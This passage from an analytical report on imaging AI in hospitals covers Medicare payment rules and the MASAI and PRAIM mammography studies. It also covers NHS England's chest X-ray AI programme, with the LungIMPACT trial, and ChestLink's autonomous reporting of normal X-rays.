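| 0 (no add-on available) | $0 | −$100,000 |

The licence costs the same however many patients the hospital scans, so the cost per patient depends on how many patients are counted. The fee works out to $100 per scan over 1,000 scans, or about $1,600 per patient over 60 or so patients. According to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, CMS asked how it should calculate a cost per case for subscription products, and whether to update the figure each year as the number of subscribers changes.

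The add-on also goes to the hospital that admits the patient. If a small hospital scans someone in its emergency department and sends them elsewhere for a thrombectomy, it pays for its own licence but gets no add-on. Yet Field and colleagues saw the largest time saving in transferred patients.

Without the add-on payment, the hospital needs another reason to pay for the software. Shorter stays would help, but in Houston the average stay fell by only 0.4 days, with a confidence interval from 2.6 days shorter to 1.7 days longer. The software might also bring in more thrombectomy patients or help a stroke centre keep its certification, but neither would bring the hospital a separate payment for the software.

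### Billing codes and the 2027 rules

Medicare still grants add-on payments for imaging AI. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports one for an Aidoc product that triages many findings on body CT. The payment runs for three years from 1 October 2026. The product has a breakthrough designation, which has let makers apply through an alternative pathway without proving a substantial clinical improvement. In April 2026, CMS proposed repealing that pathway, according to ACR.

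A product usually needs a billing code for lasting payment. The American Medical Association issues temporary codes for new services while evidence accumulates, and permanent ones for services in wide use. The retinal code 92229 is permanent. Insurers still decide separately whether to pay and how much.

A triage alert seems a poor candidate for its own billing code, because the patient still gets the same scan and the same radiologist's report. Software that produces a new measurement is a better candidate. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026), the physician Lauren Nicola says such products are making progress in Medicare's outpatient payments.

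Medicare sets outpatient rates by grouping services that cost similar amounts, and software fits badly into groups designed for ordinary clinical services. ACR reported that CMS, in its proposed rule for 2026, asked for views on how it pays for AI software. On 2 July 2026, CMS proposed an interim policy for 2027. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes the policy as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for these products.

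The proposal would rename the category "Software as a Medical Service". Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes the category as software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) counts 36 billing codes in the category. CMS would move 21 of them from the ordinary clinical groups to groups for new technology, at close to their 2026 rates. According to ACR, codes already in the new-technology groups would stay there, and CMS would not reset their rates using current claims. This would keep payments fairly stable for a year while CMS works out a permanent method.

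CMS issued the final outpatient rule on 3 November 2026. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that the rule kept milder versions of the changes hospitals most opposed, those to drug discounts and to payments across different sites of care.

Even if CMS adopted the software proposal unchanged, it would do little for Viz LVO. Thrombectomy patients are inpatients, so Medicare pays the hospital a fixed amount for the stay, and outpatient software rates don't apply. Unless the hospital can get a new add-on, the last row of the table applies.

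## Transpara: breast-screening AI tested in a randomised trial

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, is a purpose-built system that looks for signs of breast cancer on mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes offer to healthy women. Few authorised imaging products have been tested in a randomised trial. Transpara's trial enrolled almost 106,000 Swedish women and followed them for two years to see which cancers screening had missed. The history of earlier mammogram software shows why such a trial was needed.

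### The first computer-aided detection

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. CAD marks suspicious areas on the image. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients, at a total cost of more than $400 million a year.

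*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (CAD), by Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9), a growth confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. The study was not randomised, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in more than 600,000 mammograms.

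Early laboratory studies had shown that CAD software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, but not how radiologists would respond to the marks in routine work. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues cite, CAD would catch one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick it out from 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The absence of a mark could also mislead radiologists, who in an earlier experiment were less likely to report a visible lesion if CAD had not marked it.

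The physician Joshua Fenton argued in a commentary on the study that Medicare should stop covering CAD, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. CAD software had then been on the American market for 17 years.

### How the risk score sets the number of readers

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second reading adds a lot of work for a small gain, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

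The Swedish MASAI trial used Transpara to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, but radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the unmarked images. The worklist separately flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were told to recall the women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

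The results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how unevenly cancer was spread across the scores.

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The table includes only cancers that screening found. If Transpara gave a woman with cancer a low score and the single radiologist also missed the cancer, she is not counted as a cancer case in any row. A second reading of the lowest group may therefore be a better use of a radiologist's time than the table suggests.

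Radiologists could see the score while they read. Some other designs hide it to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when it was low and to look more carefully when it was high. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, so they did not simply defer to the software.

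### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination after the images were taken, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know, and each rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Funding came from Swedish public funds and the Swedish Cancer Society, not from ScreenPoint.

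The researchers checked safety after 80,000 women had joined the trial. They could have stopped it if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000), which is 29% more with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms barely differed, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. The trial did not measure reading time, and the saving in hours may be smaller if radiologists take more care when nobody will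 check their work.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not necessarily make screening better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. These tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Some grow quickly after the mammogram, but in retrospective studies about 20% to 30% already looked highly suspicious on it. The AI group should have had more interval cancers if single reading was missing important cancers, and fewer if the software was helping radiologists catch them.

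### What "non-inferior" means

The MASAI researchers first had to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse than double reading. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method can be and still be worth using for its other advantages. The MASAI team allowed up to 20% more interval cancers because of the large reduction in reading workload. The entire 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate with double reading therefore had to lie below 1.2.

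The final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The raw counts, 82 and 93, are in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). They give

ratio = (82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.88.

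The 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)), or 0.65 to 1.18.

The upper end is below 1.2, so the trial narrowly passed. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have failed. It would also have failed if both groups had had 93, because the upper end would then have reached 1.33. With so few interval cancers overall, the trial could pass only if the AI group had fewer of them than the double-reading group.

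The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Some coverage still claimed a reduction: the ecancer article says that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 570,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than ten times as many as MASAI had.

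The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Chance could explain each difference. The counts overlap, since one tumour can be in all three.

MASAI tested a whole procedure, including the score, the marks and the choice between one reader and two, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The same limitation applies to Viz LVO's alerts and group chat.

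### The German study and self-selected use

PRAIM, a larger German study, was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. The study used Vara MG, software from the German company Vara, which employs some of the researchers. The software tags more than half of examinations as "normal". If a radiologist is about to clear an examination that it rates as highly suspicious, it shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

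For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left the AI group with too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their analysis plan.

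Their correction estimates how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the "normal" tag. It then gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The correction makes a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
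| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the published analysis, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The difference in the raw data is about 8%, so more than half of the published effect comes from the correction. The correction also reverses the result for recalls.

Some correction was clearly necessary, since the raw comparison puts the AI group at a disadvantage on detection. But the statistical model doesn't cover every reason a radiologist might have had for switching viewers. For example, some may have moved an untagged examination to the old viewer because it looked worrying, which would still make AI look worse than it is. Other habits could have the opposite effect. Eisemann and colleagues ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect, and got an estimate of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9%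 to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to allow a bias more than half the size of the main result. MASAI avoided the problem by assigning participants to groups with a random-number generator.

The most direct evidence from PRAIM comes from the alerts. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

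### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. A woman with such a cancer may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, and years of needless worry. Doctors can't identify these patients, so researchers have to look for overdiagnosis by comparing groups over time.

In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group later had only 11 fewer interval cancers, leaving it with 65 more cancer diagnoses in total. Some of these cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and finding them early may help. Others may be overdiagnosed. If early detection is the main explanation, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next rounds, especially large ones. Results from those rounds have not yet been reported.

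Until then, the types of cancer found are the best available evidence. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers in the AI group and 45 in the control group. None of the extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ were of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless, and 12 were of the highest. Hernström and colleagues take this as a good sign. The evidence from invasive cancers is less clear. Of the 53 extra ones, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive, but the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group.

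Overdiagnosis also affects sensitivity, which was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. The higher sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that AI-supported screening helps women.

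PRAIM's results are more concerning. After correction, radiologists found 1.4 in situ cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. They found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, which is similar to the American experience with CAD.

### From two readers to one

American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone, so a US clinic can't save work by dropping the second reader. It would have to justify Transpara's cost through better detection or faster reading, but MASAI did not compare one radiologist using AI with one working without it.

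The FDA cleared Transpara in the US as a "concurrent reading aid", according to the intended use statement reproduced by Innolitics. ScreenPoint Medical says, however, that the CE mark allows users who practise double reading to partly replace the second reader with Transpara.

False alarms are also far more common in American screening. The specificity measured by Lehman and colleagues implies that about 8% of women without cancer had a positive mammogram, compared with about 1.5% in MASAI. The Swedish radiologists were mostly very experienced, worked at a single centre and used one make of mammography machine. A risk score could have quite a different effect on radiologists who already recall five times as many healthy women.

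Moving software between European programmes can cause problems too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service (NHS). Over 39 months of follow-up, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 stored mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it in the background at 12 working sites, its scores shifted, and they had to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious.

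### New trials and the programmes' decisions

By early 2026, the randomised MASAI trial had produced a favourable result, and screening programmes had to decide whether that was enough to adopt AI-supported reading. Gommers and colleagues think programmes may consider adopting it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, calls the trial a milestone and says its results confirm a role for AI in the future of mammography.

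England decided to run its own trial, called EDITH, first. The British government announced it in February 2025, and the NHS launched it on 23 November 2026. It has a budget of £10 million and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the number of sites as 30. Recruitment had begun by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

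The case against waiting is that radiologists are scarce now, and MASAI has already shown that AI can cut readings by almost half without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers. But England has reason to want local evidence, because it invites women every three years, while most women in MASAI came back after 18 months to two years. A cancer missed by English screening therefore has longer to grow. MASAI also tested only one product, and its results may not apply to others. A trial on this scale lets England start using AI while it collects the evidence, although the interval cancer results may take several years.

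The main American trial, PRISM, has $16 million in funding from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a non-profit. It randomly assigns mammograms to be read by radiologists either with Transpara or without AI, which is the relevant comparison when only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Predicting cancer

A mammogram can also contain information about cancers that have not yet appeared. In 2025, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from an ordinary screening mammogram. Constance Lehman, who led the 2015 study of CAD, founded the company that developed it.

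A risk estimate is useful only if it leads to care that helps the woman, such as an MRI scan when her mammogram looks clear but her risk is high. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of a different risk tool, tested this approach. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women the AI rated as high-risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an MRI. This is good evidence that MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss in these women. It doesn't show that the AI chooses women better than older methods such as measuring breast density, because the comparison includes only women the AI selected.

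### Eight years from CE mark to outcome

ScreenPoint Medical (2018) said in a February press release that its Transpara mammography software was already CE-marked. The final result of the MASAI trial came almost eight years later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By February 2018 | CE mark |
| November 2018 | First FDA clearance |
| April 2021 | MASAI enrols its first women |
| December 2022 | MASAI enrols its last women |
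| 2023 | Safety results for the first 80,000 women |
| November 2024 | FDA clears version 2.1.0 |
| February 2025 | Results on cancers found and reading workload |
| January 2026 | Results on interval cancers |

The first FDA clearance took 147 days, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. More than three years passed between the CE mark and the start of the trial. The trial took almost five years, and much of that time was unavoidable. The researchers had to wait two years after the last mammogram to count the interval cancers, and allow another six months for cases to reach the cancer registry.

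MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, but the FDA had cleared version 2.1.0 more than a year before the trial's final result came out. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. This would show whether a new version gives the same women higher or lower scores, but not how radiologists would respond to those scores. The early tests of CAD also left out radiologists' responses.

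## NHS England's chest imaging programme: from approved product to daily use

In June 2023, NHS England announced a £21 million fund for hospitals to buy AI that reads chest X-rays and chest CT scans. The products were purpose-built and already certified, and NHS England expected hospitals to be using them by December 2023. In June 2025, about a third of the hospital organisations in the programme were still not using the products.

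### What the hospitals bought

The chest X-ray is the usual first test for lung cancer, and English hospitals take more than 600,000 a month, according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*. The fund's money went to 12 imaging networks, regional groups of NHS trusts that cooperate on radiology. (A trust is an organisation that runs hospitals or other services.) Together the networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, although NHS England's page gives the number as 64. Each network chose one product for all its trusts. Six picked a chest X-ray tool from the company Annalise.ai, according to *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024).

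Most of the networks wanted software that looks for signs of lung cancer and moves urgent scans up the queue. Some also wanted it to spot misplaced feeding tubes or broken bones. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer still reports every scan, and is told to look at the AI's findings only after finishing their own reading.

### Planned and actual dates

Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the programme from March to September 2024. The team, led from University College London, studied ten of the 12 networks and looked more closely at two trusts in each of three networks. They conducted 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. One of the two missing networks declined because it was having serious trouble with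 the project, so the study may understate the difficulties.

| | Contract signed | Months late | In clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | – | December 2023 |
| Network A | March 2024 | 4 | September to December 2024 |
| Network B | May 2024 | 6 | July to December 2024 |
| Network C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 |

The plan allowed one month between signing a contract and using the software, but the three networks took two to nine months. Across the programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025.

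### Why it took so long

Choosing a product was slow because the buyers had little useful information for comparing bids. Sixteen suppliers bid for contracts with the networks in the study, and each network received between four and nine bids. Every bidder had shown that it complied with the rules of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, so the selection panels knew the products were legal to use, but not which was best for their hospitals. Panel members complained of too much technical paperwork, and some doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. They also found that bids rarely took account of the hospitals' computer systems. The networks eventually chose two of the 16 suppliers.

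The losing companies then slowed the contracting. Every network in the study received queries from them, and some companies alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some nominated a lead trust, while others had each trust do its own contracting. Ramsay and colleagues estimate that these arrangements delayed preparation by several weeks.

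The next problem was old and varied IT. A radiology department stores its images in one system and manages requests and reports in another. Trusts in the same network had often bought these systems from different companies, so engineers had to connect the AI separately at each trust. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a shared image archive, which delayed the AI but should make the next product easier to install.

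Each trust also had its own process for approving data protection and patient safety. Many would not or could not accept forms written for another trust, so staff had to redo the paperwork. Some approval committees also met infrequently. At one trust, the clinical safety officer went through the list of hazards during a long project meeting, which sped up approval. This suggests that part of the delay came from waiting for meetings rather than from the safety work itself.

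Local testing was harder to cut. Hospitals ran old scans through the software and then tried it in "shadow mode", where it processes new scans but nobody uses the results. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) add in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that networks would adjust the threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal, to control how many patients went on to have a CT scan. Raising the threshold means fewer unnecessary scans but more missed disease. The right setting depends partly on how many CT scans a hospital can do, so a regulator can't choose it in advance for every hospital.

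Suppliers usually trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. One site could not restrict the AI to trained staff because its imaging system did not control access for individual users. It decided to keep a training log instead, which would be much harder in an emergency department, where many more people look at scans. Senior doctors asked who would be accountable if the AI contributed to a missed diagnosis, but they did not get an answer in the training.

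All this work fell on departments that were short of staff, which was why they wanted the software. Contracting and preparation also overlapped with the busy winter period. Trusts with a dedicated project manager coped better, while elsewhere clinical staff ran the project on top of their normal jobs. The funding also required figures on how the service performed before the AI arrived, which seven networks struggled to supply.

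The study estimates the added weeks only for contracting, so it can't rank the causes by delay. It shows that most of them had little to do with how well the AI reads an X-ray.

### NICE's verdict

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and tests are worth using. In September 2023, three months after the fund's announcement, it published *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, an assessment of 14 certified products for patients referred for a chest X-ray by their family doctor. NICE concluded that the NHS should not use any of the products for clinical decisions until there was more evidence. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it if a clinician reviewed every X-ray and the hospital evaluated the results. Other hospitals could get it only from the company,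 through research or with money from outside the core NHS budget.

NICE's reviewers found no published evidence for ten of the 14 products. For the other four, they found 11 studies, all retrospective and many of them small. Six tested the software as hospitals would use it, by comparing specialists' performance with and without it, but none made clear where the patients came from. Of the other five studies, only one looked at patients referred by family doctors, and it tested the software without a human reader.

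The source of the patients matters because family doctors mostly order chest X-rays to rule cancer out. Hospital inpatients are more likely to have cancer and to have it at a later stage, when it is easier to see. A product tested on inpatients could therefore miss more cancers in family doctors' patients, and more of its alerts would be false. The false alerts would lead to extra CT scans, for which there was already a queue.

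NHS England was therefore paying hospitals to install a type of software that NICE considered unproven. Seeing the programme as a way to collect evidence makes the two positions easier to reconcile, and NICE lists the fund among the initiatives that should provide that evidence. But a before-and-after study of a busy hospital service provides weak evidence of whether software works.

### The LungIMPACT trial

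The LungIMPACT randomised trial tested whether moving suspicious X-rays up the queue would speed up diagnosis, which was one of the main reasons for buying the software. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 93,326 X-rays taken at five English trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. All five trusts used qXR, which is made by the Indian company Qure.ai and was one of the ten products for which NICE had found no evidence.

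The researchers randomised days rather than patients. The software analysed every X-ray and showed its marks to whoever wrote the report. On roughly half the days, it also flagged suspicious X-rays in the worklist for immediate reporting.

| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (those within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
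| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

The reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis significantly faster. The researchers call this conclusive, which slightly overstates the evidence. Only 558 patients had lung cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way on a 46-day wait.

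The evidence on CT scans is more precise, but many of the scans had nothing to do with the original X-ray, so the researchers looked separately at those done within 14 days. Waiting times for these scans were almost identical with prioritisation on or off, but slightly more patients had a scan within 14 days when it was on (3.4% against 3.0%). This was not a planned outcome of the trial, and randomising whole days makes chance differences more likely, but prioritisation may have affected who got an early scan. If so, the effect was too small to show up in the time to diagnosis.

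The result was disappointing most likely because reporting the X-ray is a small part of the wait. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." England's national guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the 2,766 scans done within 14 days met that target.

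An earlier, much smaller trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. Unlike LungIMPACT, it changed what happened after the report. Radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under the usual arrangements, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the trial had only 49 patients with cancer.

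Both groups in LungIMPACT had the software, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from using it. The software might still help by finding cancers that people miss. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the software had classified the X-ray as abnormal but a person had reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both.

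However, acting on every alert would create extra work. The software and the human report disagreed about something on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which includes 1,756 disagreements nobody reviewed.) On the X-rays in dispute, fewer than one in five of the software's alerts for a lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer, were correct. Establishing whether the extra cancers found justify the extra work would require a trial comparing hospitals with and without the AI. LungIMPACT's planned economic analysis will address only part of that question.

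### Costs and the national rollout

The University College London team and its partners then studied the fund's tools in use. *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (Nuffield Trust, 2026), written by three of the researchers, reports that the software prioritised about 90% of the X-rays that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. Radiology departments were more likely to report suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent X-rays. Other results varied between trusts. The number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some and fell in others, and the researchers could not tell why. Results were better where there was no serious shortage of CT scanning, which is consistent with LungIMPACT's findings.

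The team's economic analysis found the AI cost-effective, because costs were lower and patients' health slightly better than in the period just before hospitals introduced it. But the gain in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, was "negligible". The saving is also uncertain, because the hospitals reconstructed their implementation costs afterwards and left notable gaps. At one site, the supplier went bankrupt and the trust had to stop using the tool, losing whatever it had put into installing it.

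The UK government nevertheless announced another £20 million in June 2026 to expand the programme and bring the X-ray tools to every English trust by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and credits it with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million people. That looks like a count of everyone whose scan the software processed, since nobody could know that each of them got a result sooner. A month later, an NHS England official put the number of X-rays at 3.2 million in *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World. By then the software was used on about a third of chest X-rays in England.

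The same official said that the time to report an abnormal X-ray had fallen from about eight days to four, and the time for all X-rays from five days to four. Faster reports help anxious patients, and LungIMPACT found them too. But these are before-and-after figures, and Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks had been reorganising their reporting at the same time, which was reducing backlogs even before the AI was switched on. Reordering a queue also doesn't change the average wait, so if the overall figures are averages, something other than reordering must have produced at least part of the improvement.

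### Whether regulation was the bottleneck

The tools arrived many months late in most places, even though the fund had removed the two obstacles that companies complain about most, approval and payment. This makes the fund a good test of whether regulators are to blame for delays, as people who want AI in hospitals sooner often claim. Faster certification would not have connected the tools to hospitals' image archives. Once the tools arrived, the shortage of CT scans and clinic appointments limited what they could achieve.

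This argument is limited because the fund considered only products that already had approval, so its results can't show how many useful ones never reached the market. Some of the local delay also came from a kind of regulation that each trust carried out separately. A national safety and data protection review that every trust accepted might have saved months, but it could have missed problems specific to one hospital's systems.

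NICE's assessment is a reason to doubt that lighter approval would help much. Companies could already sell these products without published evidence from the kind of patients the NHS wanted to use them on. If certification required even less, hospitals would have to check more themselves, and the selection panels were already struggling.

British rules probably limit the software's benefits to hospitals more than they delay its arrival. A person has to report every X-ray, so the AI saves little reading time and, as NICE warned, may add to it. Software that could report clearly normal X-rays by itself might save much more. Ramsay and colleagues expect that changes to British regulation could allow more autonomy of this kind, and say that routine monitoring and independent studies would then be important. But Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told Nuffield Trust that the biggest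 surprise was how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' impact. Sherlaw-Johnson was also surprised that trusts' ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites got the money.

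## ChestLink: X-rays reported without a radiologist, and European law

ChestLink is a purpose-built system that reads chest X-rays and reports some of them as normal without a radiologist seeing them. In NHS England's programme, a person had to report every X-ray, which limited the time the software could save. The Lithuanian company Oxipit designed ChestLink to remove that step for the clearest cases. Oxipit (2022) announced in March that ChestLink had received a European certificate, and called it the first approved imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously. That claim holds at most for radiology, because LumineticsCore had been making retinal diagnoses without a doctor since 2018. More than four years after Oxipit's announcement, most of the hospitals that have described how they use ChestLink still have a doctor sign the reports.

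### Which X-rays it clears

ChestLink writes a report only when its confidence that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal exceeds a threshold called the operating point. It leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. A strict threshold misses almost no disease but clears few X-rays. Oxipit chose a very strict one because nobody would check the reports.

In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit gives two reasons for not also automating reports on abnormal X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about faint abnormalities, so there is no settled answer for the software to match. Radiologists also know the patient's history, whereas ChestLink analyzes only the current images, without comparing them to earlier X-rays.

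Oxipit recommends that hospitals introduce the product in three stages. It first runs on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear there. It then drafts reports for staff to check, and finally it reports alone.

### The Danish study

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients (median age 69) at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Two chest radiologists graded each X-ray without seeing the software's answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 429 X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 that were critically abnormal.

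ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28.0% (95% confidence interval 23.8 to 32.5). It wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1% (98.3 to 99.6). According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), nine of the ten had only unimportant findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth patient was a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. His X-ray showed very faint signs of pneumonia, and the hospital had also reported it as normal.

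The hospitals' original reports noted an abnormality on only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. ChestLink was more sensitive than the radiologists, as Plesner told RSNA, but it treated more than nine in ten of all the X-rays as possibly abnormal, and treating every X-ray that way would give a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists also have good reason to leave harmless abnormalities, such as an extra rib, out of their reports.

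### A day's work of 1,000 X-rays

The number of X-rays ChestLink takes off a radiologist's list depends on how many patients have something wrong. If a share p of the X-rays is abnormal,

share cleared = (1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity).

The first term counts normal X-rays the software clears correctly, and the second counts abnormal ones it clears by mistake. In the Danish hospitals, p was 0.72. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the software would correctly clear about 78 and wrongly clear about 7, fewer than one of them critical. Radiologists would have to read the other 915, of which about 200 would be normal.

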